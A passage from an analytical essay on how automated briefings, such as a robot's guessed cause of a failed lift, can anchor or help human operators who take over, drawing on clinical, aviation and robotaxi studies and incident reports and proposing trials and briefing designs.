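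But amber also reduced interventions when vehicles needed help. For those vehicles, "probably temporary" was in effect a wrong briefing. Without it, a person might have noticed that the traffic light had turned green and the car hadn't moved. Needless and necessary interventions both fell, which suggests that amber made people less ready to act in general. Better judgement should have reduced only the needless ones.

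Participants may still have been checking the video. Bogg and Birrell counted interventions, so their results don't distinguish a person who studied the video and chose to wait from one who never looked. An eye tracker could have separated the two.

The extra interventions may instead have been a sensible response to a visibly wrong status. When amber failed to appear, the border presumably stayed green, which meant in the colour key that the vehicle was not stopped. Anyone who saw a stationary car with a running timer and a green border had good reason to suspect a fault. To isolate the effect of amber, the experimenters would have had to compare it with no coloured border at all. The events without an alert also came at the end, when people may have been more tired or more practised.

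Whether such an alert is worthwhile depends partly on how often vehicles get stuck. Suppose it lowers the chance of intervention by ten percentage points at every stop. If 10 of 100 stops need help, the alert prevents nine needless interventions for each necessary one. If only 1 in 100 needs help, it prevents 99 needless interventions for each necessary one. The second ratio looks much better, but one missed intervention could outweigh the benefit if the vehicle is stuck somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

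People relied heavily on the text messages too. When a message requested help, they provided it 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. Some vehicles got stuck without requesting help, so the 94% includes missed failures as well as correct decisions not to intervene. Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. This could work well when the software detects a problem, but a vehicle that has misjudged its situation would still send the reassuring message, just as a robot might report that it is ready to continue when it hasn't detected a worker crouching behind it.

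### How often software names the wrong cause

The danger in version A depends on how often the briefing is wrong, and published error rates vary widely. Das and colleagues trained software to write explanations from the simulated robot's data. In an office not included in its training, the software gave the right explanation 82% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. It often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects.

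Das and colleagues then tested the best version's explanations on people. Participants identified causes about as well with these explanations as with correct handwritten ones, and better than with none. If the best version made errors as often as the average one, each person would have seen about two wrong explanations in twelve. So some people probably saw a wrong cause, but the researchers didn't report those cases separately. They also gave participants a score after each answer, which could have taught participants to be wary of the explanations.

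More recent results for grasping are much worse. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. They asked six openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to diagnose each failure from eight camera frames, and checked the answers against the cause they had set. The best model was right 34% of the time, whereas always naming the most common cause would have scored 40%.

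The camera images were a large part of the problem. Even classifiers trained for this task reached only about 55% accuracy from images, compared with 99% from the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper. When the vision-language models were given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six beat the 40% baseline, but with only 46% to 54% accuracy. By the break-even calculation from the clinical trials, a suggested cause that is right half the time would help operators only with failures they could rarely diagnose alone.

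The models did a little better at explaining why a robot couldn't find an object. When Pathak and Krishna made them choose a cause, two models scored 39% and 42%, compared with 31% for always naming the most common cause and 91% for a trained classifier. Pathak and Krishna write in their summary that no model beat the 31% baseline from images, but their results table shows that these two did.

The models' stated confidence was useless. On grasp failures, one always gave 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Moving that answer from last to first in the list of options cut one model's use of it from 100% to between 3% and 6%. If a model like this writes "probably wet", the operator can't infer from "probably" how likely water is.

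These models were fairly small, and stronger ones may do better. The simulated images also lacked clues that a real camera might show, such as an arm sagging under a heavy object. But the test was easy in another respect, because every drop had one of three known causes: the object was heavy, slippery or weakly gripped. Software that must choose from this list would have to pick one of the three for a strapped box too, so its 99% accuracy on the listed causes does not measure how well it handles straps.

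Operators may also receive worse briefings than the software's overall accuracy suggests, because a robot may ask for help mainly when its diagnosis is unreliable. Pathak and Krishna calculated when a robot should ask a person for help. In their example, a correct repair carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 11, and asking first adds 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability *p*, acting on it carries an average penalty of 11 − 10*p*. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%, and after an unhelpful answer the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore carries an average penalty of 6 − 1.5*p*, so the robot should ask whenever *p* is below about 0.59.

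A robot that could judge case by case when to ask for help would send people the failures it understood least. Suppose its software correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 failures. It repairs 800 by itself, 780 of them with the right diagnosis, and passes the other 200 to operators. Operators would then get the right diagnosis in only 120 of 200 takeovers, or 60%, although the company could truthfully claim 90% accuracy. The tested models were far less selective. Their decisions to ask for help didn't reflect the downsides of asking, and most showed little sign of being able to distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

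The way a robot words a question can also brief the operator. Pathak and Krishna closely examined the questions from two models, and neither model ever asked what had gone wrong. When the robot couldn't find an object, nearly all the questions sought to confirm a cause the models had already suggested. A scripted stand-in for a person usually named the true cause whatever the question, and a single answer raised the models' accuracy to between 70% and 81%. But a real operator who is asked "Is the box wet?" might see a damp patch, answer yes and never look for the strap.

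Large language models can also write convincing explanations based on bad data. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had three older commercial models explain the actions of software that controlled a simulated electricity supply. They fed the controller false readings of demand for ten steps. None of the 30 explanations mentioned anything unusual, and each gave a plausible reason based on the false readings. The error was only slightly larger than the controller's normal error, so a simple alarm might have missed it too.

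In a second test, the models justified 51 of 60 actions that went in the wrong direction. This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because their instructions were to explain why the controller had chosen the action, not to judge whether it was right. Raval and colleagues say they did not test whether fluent but false explanations mislead readers.

It's unclear how well these rates would carry over to robots at work. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, blame a shortage of varied failure data for the poor performance of vision-language models in unfamiliar settings. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) notes that several existing robot benchmarks cover what to do and how to do it, but not what went wrong and why. A company that wants to know how often its briefings are wrong will probably have to inspect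 a sample of its own failures.

### The missing trial

Searches up to October 2026 found no trial that deliberately gave a wrong or incomplete cause to people taking over a robot. Such a trial could be modelled on the stockroom example.

The researchers would recruit people who work as remote operators and build a mock stockroom, with a dummy in place of a human worker. They would prepare two boxes that look alike from the robot's head camera, one wet and one strapped to the shelf. For each planted failure, the operator would receive one of three messages.

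| Message | Wet box | Strapped box |
|---|---|---|
| "Lift failed; robot stopped" | No cause named | No cause named |
| "Lift failed; box surface probably wet" | Correct cause | Wrong cause |
| "Lift failed; box probably strapped" | Wrong cause | Correct cause |

Each message is paired with both boxes, so the cause it names is right for one box and wrong for the other. Differences between right and wrong briefings therefore can't arise just because one box is harder to diagnose or one message is more persuasive.

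Some of these scenes would also contain a hazard that none of the messages mentions. In some, the researchers would place the dummy in a crouch behind the robot, outside the default view. In others, they would balance a bottle on the edge of a shelf, in plain view but away from the box. They couldn't use the leak from the original example, because it would also wet the strapped box. They would track eye and camera movements to see whether operators who missed a hazard had looked at it.

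To test for anchoring, the researchers would compare how often operators find the true cause after a briefing that names the wrong cause and after one that names none. For version B, they would compare how often operators notice the hazard before moving the robot, after a briefing that names the correct cause and after one that names none. If operators who are told the correct cause notice the hazard more often, the briefing has freed them to look around, and the main worry about version B is mistaken.

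The planted failures would have to be rare, because operators would soon start looking for dummies if every fourth call contained one. Most calls should be ordinary failures with correct briefings and no hidden danger, handled at the pace of a normal shift. Operators should get their usual safety training but no special warning about the planted hazards, since a warning may be what protected the participants in Warden's search experiments. Operators also shouldn't get a score after each call.

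The two halves of the trial need very different numbers of operators. These estimates assume one planted failure per operator and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If a wrong cause lowered correct diagnoses from 95% to 65%, as it did among the Basel physicians, about 24 operators per group would be enough. If a correct cause lowered the share who notice a hazard from 50% to 35%, the trial would need about 170 per group. For a drop of 4.5 percentage points, the middle of Warden's estimate for missed targets, it would need about 1,900 per group. Giving each operator several planted failures would reduce these numbers, but only the first failure would be unexpected.

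A robot company could therefore test the effect of wrong causes with a few dozen of its own staff. Testing for missed hazards would probably take several companies working together, or a simulator that many operators could use from their normal desks. If Das and colleagues still have the answers from their second study, they might be able to start without recruiting anyone, by comparing how people did when the software's explanation was right and when it was wrong.

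## Hospital records and accident reports

Until someone runs that trial, the best evidence from real work comes from hospital records and accident inquiries. Nobody assigned the briefings at random, so something other than the briefing may explain what people did. But the doctors and operators were doing their normal jobs, and no experimenter had planted errors for them to find.

### Three letters on a triage note

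In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a nurse writes down the reason for a patient's visit before a doctor sees the patient. For someone with heart failure who is struggling to breathe, the nurse might write "SOB", for shortness of breath, or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compared what doctors did after each kind of note, using records of 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018.

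Every patient in the study already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the extra letters were accurate, but they also suggested a cause for that day's breathlessness. Heart failure is often the cause, but sometimes it is a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the diagnosis that the Basel students wrongly accepted.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
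| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Patients given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolisms found in the emergency department | 2 of 4,219 | 231 of 97,699 |
| Embolisms found within 30 days, including those | 43 of 4,219 (1.0%) | 1,081 of 97,699 (1.1%) |

The first three rows are adjusted for differences between the patients. The last two are raw counts and exclude patients who had an embolism before the visit. Doctors who read "CHF" looked harder for heart failure, but they tested about a third fewer patients for embolism and took 15.5 minutes longer to test those they did test.

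Nurses added the letters to only 4.1% of the notes, and tended to add them for patients with worse heart failure. About 44% of these patients had been in hospital for it in the previous year, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also less likely to have a racing heart, low oxygen, recent cancer or an earlier clot, all of which point to a clot, so a good doctor would have tested them less often even without reading the note.

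Ly and colleagues adjusted for all of these differences, as well as age, sex, race, other heart and lung disease, recent surgery, how long the patient had had heart failure, and when the visit took place. They also compared patients seen by the same doctor, so the result can't be due only to cautious doctors working in hospitals where nurses wrote shorter notes. The gap in testing shrank only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that any unmeasured difference would have to matter much more than the measured ones to explain it.

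Such a difference could still exist, because the records did not show whether a patient was coughing blood or had a swollen leg, or whether the nurse recognised someone who came in with heart failure every few months. Ly and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors were responding to the patient rather than the note, since a man who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. An early explanation would still have shaped the doctor's search, but if it came from the patient, a hospital that changed only its notes would see little benefit.

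The finding about missed clots rests on very few cases. Doctors found two embolisms among the patients with the label, but would have found about ten if the rate had been the same in both groups. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about three times in a thousand, but with four more cases among the labelled patients, the gap would be hard to tell from chance.

Within 30 days the two groups had nearly the same rate of diagnosed embolism. Ly and colleagues infer that the underlying risk was the same, and that the label therefore delayed diagnoses without justifying less testing. This is plausible, though the confidence interval allows for a risk from about a fifth lower to a third higher in the labelled group. The inference also assumes that an embolism missed at first keeps causing problems until it is diagnosed. Patients who died of an undiagnosed clot, or recovered from one, would not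 appear in the count. Ly and colleagues also do not know whether the delays hurt anyone.

Testing fewer patients can be reasonable, because a scan takes time and exposes the patient to radiation. On the adjusted figures, doctors delayed roughly one diagnosis for every 30 patients they spared a test. In the unlabelled group, they made one emergency diagnosis for about every 58 patients they tested. If the label had led doctors to skip only the tests least likely to find an emergency, they should have delayed fewer than one diagnosis per 58 skipped tests, but they seem to have delayed more. But this calculation also depends on those two cases.

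For a remote operator, the nearest equivalent is a briefing that mentions a known problem, such as "this robot's left gripper has slipped before". The briefing would be true and often relevant, but the operator might still check the gripper first and the shelf late or not at all. The effect on experienced doctors was much smaller than in the Basel trial. They had the patient in front of them and a full medical record, which is more information than a remote operator gets.

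### How a provisional label hardens

After the triage note is written, the patient may move to a ward, where a different team takes over. Kshatri's review of these transfers gives examples of how staff can come to treat a guess as fact. A patient admitted with "gastritis" may be having a heart attack, and one admitted with "anxiety" may have a lung clot. The examples are his own and he did not collect new data, so they illustrate the process but do not measure it.

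One of them describes how treatment can remove the evidence, which the experiments left out. A patient with sepsis arrives with dangerously low blood pressure, gets fluids, and reaches the ward with a normal reading. Unless somebody passes on the first reading, the ward team will see a patient who looks well. In the stockroom, one operator might wipe the robot's fingers and reset it before leaving. The next operator then reads "wet box" and finds no water, but can't tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or her colleague had cleaned up.

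Pending tests cause a similar problem. Kshatri points out that results often arrive after the patient has left the emergency department, and that it may be unclear who should read them. A result that would have overturned the diagnosis can go unread.

The diagnosis can also determine which doctor reviews it. Many hospitals send patients to cardiology, neurology or general medicine based on the suspected illness. A cardiologist is well placed to treat a heart problem, but may be less likely than a generalist to consider a lung problem. Similarly, if a robot company sends every "grip failure" to its gripper specialists, they may be less likely to look for causes outside the gripper.

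An incoming doctor could interrupt this process by asking questions, but unwritten rules seem to govern when. For *Medical handovers*, Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 intensive care handovers between trainee doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital. The patient was a mannequin, but the cases came from real former patients. Each handover lasted four to seven minutes and followed much the same stages: who the patient was, why they had been admitted, their medical history, what had happened before admission, their current condition, the tasks ahead, and finally questions.

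During the first four stages, the incoming doctors said little except "yes", "okay" or "hmhm". The outgoing doctors ended their phrases on a slightly rising tone and began the next with "uh", both of which signal that a speaker intends to continue. When the handover reached the patient's present condition, incoming doctors said something more substantial in eight of the 12 handovers, though only once in four of those eight. They often had to talk over their colleague, and mostly wanted something repeated or confirmed. Questions came easily only in the last two stages. Half of the outgoing doctors invited them, and in the other handovers the incoming doctor began asking uninvited.

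By the time a newcomer feels comfortable asking "why do we think that?", she has already agreed, at least politely, to the whole story leading up to it. Harms and colleagues did not test whether earlier questions would catch more errors, and none of the stories was deliberately wrong. All twelve handovers took place in one hospital, so the pattern may also reflect local manners. The study still gives some reason to doubt that conversation alone corrects a handover, and an operator who reads a line of text has nobody to ask.

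### What a newcomer can see

An incoming operator can adopt the outgoing operator's mistaken explanation, but she can also notice that it is wrong. She hasn't spent an hour acting on it and has no earlier decision to defend.

Cooper, Long and colleagues (1982), in *Critical Incidents Associated with Intraoperative Exchanges of Anesthesia Personnel*, studied changeovers between anaesthetists, who often relieve one another during an operation. They identified 96 incidents that involved a changeover. The relieving anaesthetist discovered an error or its cause in 28 of them, and the changeover itself caused or contributed to an error in ten.

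The ratio of nearly three to one is encouraging, but it probably makes newcomers look better at catching errors than they are. An error that the relieving anaesthetist discovers is memorable, while one that both anaesthetists miss, and that does no visible harm, is never reported. The list also leaves out the many handovers at which nothing was wrong, so it can't show how likely a newcomer is to spot a mistake.

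The relieving anaesthetists had probably been briefed, because somebody who takes over an anaesthetised patient would normally hear a summary of the case, so a lack of briefing probably doesn't explain why they discovered the incidents. They would also have had the patient, the machine and the chart within reach. But Cooper and colleagues' totals aren't broken down by what was said at the changeover, so they can't show whether a fuller briefing made discovery more or less likely.

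A well-known case of a newcomer arriving at an accident comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) describes what happened. At about 4 a.m. a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out. This showed only that the power that opened the valve was off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign of a leak, but the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident.

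At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a second valve on the same line, and the leak stopped. One of them testified that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested it. The commission also mentions that a telephone question from the reactor manufacturer's representative may have prompted it. In both versions the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours at the panel.

The commission's account does not establish what the supervisor had heard when he walked in. If a colleague had told him that the relief valve was shut and he checked anyway, he overcame a wrong briefing. If nobody had told him anything, the lack of a briefing may be why he saw the problem. A robot company would draw quite different lessons from these two possibilities, and the case can't support either lesson.

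The supervisor's fresh look led to the right suggestion, but that was not enough on its own. After the leak was stopped, the operators still did not grasp how much water the reactor had lost, and almost another hour passed before they began to replace it by high-pressure injection.

A remote operator is always a newcomer in this sense, because she had no part in the failed lift. But she may have only a single camera picture, while the supervisor could read a wall of instruments.

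### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and then moved forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

After a collision, the software in a Cruise car either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. Which it did depended on the type of collision, including whether the impact was at the front or the side, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise said that in this case the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, and the car pulled forward.

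This resembles version A of the failed lift, because a wrong early classification led to a harmful remedy. But the software made the choice. It would be anchoring only if a person had received the wrong classification and then judged the scene by it.

The remote staff are the obvious candidates. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), describes what they would have received. Within seconds of a collision, the car generated a computerised video with its direction, path and other technical data, and a member of the remote assistance team viewed it. Notes from an internal review about a week later record that one remote operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side", which suggests the movement had begun before that operator could have influenced it.

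The lawyers learned of these two people only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the only remaining record of their evidence is another person's notes.

According to another set of notes, Cruise employees prepared for a meeting with NHTSA on the morning after the accident. One proposed to explain that remote assistance had characterised the event as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the intended response. That label is hard to reconcile with an operator having seen a person thrown onto the bonnet. The report does not establish who chose the label, whether they chose it before or after watching the video, or whether anyone on the remote team saw the words "side impact". Because these details are missing, the record doesn't support a claim that the software's classification anchored the remote staff.

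The overnight response in the company's offices looks more like diagnostic momentum. The longest video available at first lasted 14 seconds and did not show the car dragging the woman. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer working from the remote assistance data told colleagues that the car had moved. Staff kept giving reporters the original statement well into the afternoon and did not delete it from their plans until 13 October.

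But momentum doesn't explain most of that period, because by about 7 a.m. the company's leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the public account. Senior communications staff knew the statement was untrue while the team was still using it. Better briefings would not have prevented this choice about what to disclose.

One small episode comes closer to version B. At 9:05 a.m. a Cruise vice-president helped show the full 45-second video to an adviser from the mayor's office. She knew that the Nissan had caused the first impact, but nobody had told her about the dragging. She later told the lawyers that she noticed the car move again but not that it was dragging someone. The explanation she had for the first impact may have satisfied her. However, only one of the video's nine panes showed the dragging, and the internet connection kept failing, so she might have missed it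 whatever she believed.

### A school bus in Austin

The second case has a much clearer record of the exchange between the vehicle and the person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

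A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

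The machine's prompt suggested the right idea, and an agent who gave it too much weight would have answered "Yes". Anchoring on the prompt therefore doesn't explain the person's serious mistake. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the theory that people accept whatever the machine suggests.

There are several other possible explanations. The agent may not have been able to see the lights or the stop arms clearly. Other cars were driving past, which may have suggested that the signals were off. The prompt also combines two questions, so "No" could mean "not a school bus" or "no active signals". Or the agent may have been used to false alarms from such prompts. If 98 of the last 100 had been about buses parked with their lights off, answering "No" would have become a reasonable habit. The NTSB has not yet published what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at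 it, and has not determined a probable cause.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted a month before this incident, describes a software defect in which cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus's signals were off. Waymo reported that all the affected cars had received new software. On 12 January the car did stop, and it moved only after the agent's answer. The newcomer here did the opposite of the supervisor at Three Mile Island, by giving an answer that overrode the system's correct initial assessment.

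Waymo could investigate whether the prompt's wording or the pictures caused the error by replaying the same pictures to other agents during ordinary shifts. Some would see the original prompt, some would see two separate questions about the bus and its signals, and some would describe what the bus was doing. If most agents given the original prompt also answered "No" but the others described the stop arms correctly, the wording would be the likely cause. If none of the agents could see the stop arms, the likely cause would be the pictures.

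### Why accident reports can't show how common the problem is

Everyone who reads these reports knows the outcome. This can change their judgement, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff, who later helped to run the fault-tree experiments, had people read about historical events and rate how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

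Hindsight bias makes anchoring easy to find. Suppose the robot in version B has hit the worker, and a safety manager reviews the recording. He notices a shadow at the edge of the picture that he would have missed if he hadn't known about the accident. He sees the line about the wet box and concludes that it distracted the operator from the shadow. He may be right, but the same operator may have read a similar line and ignored a similar shadow on 500 earlier calls, when the shadow was a stack of crates.

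A fairer review would mix the accident call with, say, 19 uneventful ones, stop each recording just before the robot moves, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to pick out the careless calls. If they pick the accident call no more often than the others, the operator's conduct was normal for that job, and the manager should examine the job itself.

Even a perfect reconstruction of an accident doesn't show how often the same error occurs. One wrong answer about a school bus would be much more alarming if Waymo's agents handle ten such prompts a week than if they handle thousands. Senator Markey's office found that the companies do not disclose such figures.

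Counting the accidents that followed a briefing is no better, because most takeovers may include one. Suppose that a company handles a million takeovers, 900,000 with a briefing that names a cause and 100,000 without one, and that these briefings halve the accident rate from two per 1,000 takeovers to one. There would be 900 accidents after a briefing and 200 without one. An investigator would find a named cause in 82% of the accident files and might well recommend abolishing the briefings, even though they had prevented another 900 accidents.

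Cases can still prove that a failure is possible when an engineer has assumed it isn't. Before January 2026, a designer might have argued that a remote person would never wave a car past a school bus with its stop arms out. To learn how often such failures happen, and whether a briefing makes them more likely, a company also needs records of the uneventful calls. Ly and colleagues could compare two kinds of triage note because the hospitals had kept every visit, including the tens of thousands in which nothing was missed. A robot company could do the same if it saved each briefing, what the operator looked at, and the cause that someone later confirmed.

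## Briefings that separate evidence from conclusions and state what is unknown

A company can rewrite its briefings without waiting for those records. The briefing "Grip slipped; box surface probably wet" combines an observation with a guess and leaves out everything the robot couldn't detect. A designer could remove the guess, state how reliable it is, list other possible causes, or add what the sensors missed. Only the last change gives the operator any information about the worker behind the robot.

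### Describing the situation without recommending an action

Cockpit designers distinguish between a status display, which describes a problem, and a command display, which recommends a response. Crocoll and Coury compared the two in 1990. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested both with 27 pilots flying simulated approaches in icing conditions.

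Each pilot flew 20 approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight of them, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. The location matters because the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot pushes the nose down to recover from a stalled wing but pulls back to recover from a stalled tailplane. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display recommending what to do. The aids were right 70% of the time.

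*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a stall rate of 30% without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information. By the break-even formula from the clinical trials, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to avoid increasing the number of stalls. At 70%, it would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 39%. Both estimates assume that the approaches were equally difficult whether the aid was right or wrong. The 89% may come from only a few approaches, since the published figure, 88.89%, is eight ninths rounded to two decimal places.

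Bragg and colleagues do not give separate stall rates for the two displays. But Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. They suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

However, the "status" in this experiment was also a diagnosis, because a display that shows ice on the tailplane identifies a cause. The experiment therefore supports removing "retry with firmer grip" from a briefing, but it is less clear whether it supports removing "probably wet" too. The closest comparison is with pilots who had no aid and had to work out where the ice was from their instruments and the feel of the aircraft. Compared with them, pilots with an aid stalled 12 percentage points less often when the aid was right and 59 points more often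 when it was wrong.

Leaving the cause out of the briefing would also discard information that the operator can't easily replace. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, trained software diagnosed failed grasps far more accurately from force readings than from pictures. If the operator has only pictures and is told only "hands slid", she has to diagnose the failure from the less informative source.

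A designer could instead keep the recommendation and show the facts behind it. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tested a decision aid of this kind for reassigning surveillance and reconnaissance equipment. Showing the context is meant to let people judge whether the software is using suitable data. In the stockroom, an operator who reads "wet, inferred from slip pattern only" at least knows that no sensor detected any water.

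Whether to give an operator a command or a status display depends on how much time there is. Bragg and colleagues prefer a command when a pilot must act immediately, even at some risk of the wrong action, and a status display when there is more time or a mistake would be very serious. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) similarly recommends extensive automation of decisions for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. An operator whose car has stopped on a railway crossing may need a command, while a robot in front of a shelf can usually wait for someone to look at the box.

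### Stating how confident the software is

If the briefing does name a cause, the operator needs to know how far to trust that particular diagnosis. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) point out in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that an overall reliability figure is little help with this. They gave one group of 15 instructor pilots only the overall reliability of an icing aid. Another 15 also saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its own performance. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches, and the group with the updated estimate had significantly fewer icing-related stalls.

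An invented example shows how this could help an operator. Suppose the software names the right cause in 700 of 1,000 stops, and an operator working alone would find it in 60% of them. If she knows only the overall figure, she does best by always following the software, which gives her 700 right causes and 300 wrong ones. Now suppose the software marks 600 stops as high confidence and gets 570 of them right, and marks the other 400 as low confidence and gets 130 right. If she follows it on the first 600 and investigates the other 400 herself, she gets 570 + 240 = 810 right.

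The low-confidence failures are probably harder for people too, so 240 may be optimistic. But she would need to solve only about a third of them to do better than the software.

Confidence ratings that don't track accuracy would make operators less accurate. If the software were right 70% of the time in both groups, the same operator would get 420 + 240 = 660 right, or 40 fewer than if she had ignored the ratings. The models that Pathak and Krishna tested gave confidence scores that didn't track accuracy. A company should check scores against confirmed causes before displaying them. If the software is right in only 60 of 100 stops that it rated at 90%, operators shouldn't see that rating.

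Graphics can convey uncertainty without numbers. *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty* (2002) tested a simulated radar screen on which the system could not identify contacts with certainty. People who saw only degraded icons did as well as or better than people who saw probabilities, depending on the measure. A briefing could likewise use a faint, broken outline round the box when the diagnosis is weak, which would add no text to read.

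A high confidence score does not reveal the worker in version B. It might make matters worse if operators respond to it as Yeh's participants did to more reliable cues, by paying less attention to everything else.

### Listing more than one cause

A list of possible causes could keep the operator from settling on one too early. Earlier experiments offer some support for this, since having two named possibilities seemed to help both the players of Wason's number puzzle and the Norwegian medical students. Neither experiment tested a list in a handover briefing.

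The list can also mislead. Suppose the software can identify only three causes and reports "wet 70%, too heavy 20%, weak grip 10%". The percentages add up to 100, so they leave out any other cause, such as a strap. Each one is a probability that assumes the true cause is among the three. If a company's inspections show that 20% of failures have some other cause, the probabilities fall to 56% for a wet box, 16% for a heavy box and 8% for a weak grip.

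The briefing should therefore include "something else 20%", although the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will give this line too little weight. Including a finding that would count against every cause on the list may help more. For example, "if the fingers are dry and the box is light, look for something holding it" gives the operator a reason to doubt the whole list and somewhere to look next. This kind of knowledge seemed to protect the Dutch residents from misleading features.

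To prepare such a line, somebody has to find out what distinguishes the causes and check that the operator can see it. Even then the line could fail, because a strapped box may also be damp.

### "No person detected" and "area not observed"

To warn the operator about places the robot couldn't see, the briefing has to describe the limits of the robot's sensors. Bragg and colleagues describe a fictional accident that shows why. An aircraft approaches an airport in icing conditions, and the de-icing equipment on its tail fails. The ice probe is on the nose, so even an accurate reading gives the crew no information about how bad the ice on the tail has become, and the tailplane stalls.

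Checking for ice themselves would not necessarily help the pilots. Bragg and colleagues report a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by visual checks. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, and they need some reason to suspect ice before they look.

The stockroom has the same problem. In the earlier example, a worker is behind the robot in 20 of every 1,000 stops, and good sensors would detect 94% of these workers. The table shows the risk that remains when the system gives no warning, if the robot observes only half of the area behind it and workers are equally likely to be in either half.

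| Coverage behind the robot | Accurate message when nobody is detected | Chance that a worker is there |
|---|---|---|
| The whole area | "No person detected behind robot" | About 1 in 800 |
| The left half | "No person detected behind left; behind right not observed" | About 1 in 90 |
| None | "Area behind robot not observed" | 1 in 50 |

"No person detected" would be literally true in all three cases, although the risk is about 16 times higher in the last than in the first. An operator would reasonably take it to mean that the area had been checked for people.

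The briefing needs a similar message for failed sensors. If it includes "Rear camera blocked since 14:10", she knows the robot cannot see an area it normally watches. But if the lens is only smeared, the camera may still report that it is working. The briefing could also list checks the software did not make, such as looking for liquids or for objects about to fall.

Software can already list omissions in hospital handoffs. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, built an assistant that listens to trainees practising a handoff from the operating room to intensive care. It compares their discussion with a 38-item checklist and, at the end, displays the items they did not discuss. Twenty trainees tried it in pairs, and their ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly from those for a paper checklist.

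Jalilian and colleagues designed this as a teaching tool. They measured errors in its notes and the trainees' experience of using it, which doesn't show whether a list of omissions would help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis. A surgeon may also have examined something listed as "not discussed" and forgotten to mention it. The assistant can report an omission only if the item is on its checklist.

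In tests with five scripted handoffs, its notes contained an average of 3.6 errors, most often incorrect information. A similar mistake in a robot's briefing could be dangerous, because an operator who reads "rear area clear" when no camera covered that area may be less careful than one who reads nothing. Engineers can avoid some of this risk by calculating the blind areas from camera positions and a log of which sensors were working, instead of asking a language model to describe them.

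The case for a "not observed" line rests mainly on reasoning like this, not on trials in which operators received one. There is reason for caution, because training Skitka's students to keep watching the gauges when the aid was silent didn't significantly reduce the number of events they missed. "Area behind robot not observed" is more specific than that training because it names a place to look, but that may not be enough. Researchers could test the line fairly easily by adding it to half the briefings in the mock stockroom and counting how many operators in each group find the dummy.

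### What structured handoffs have achieved

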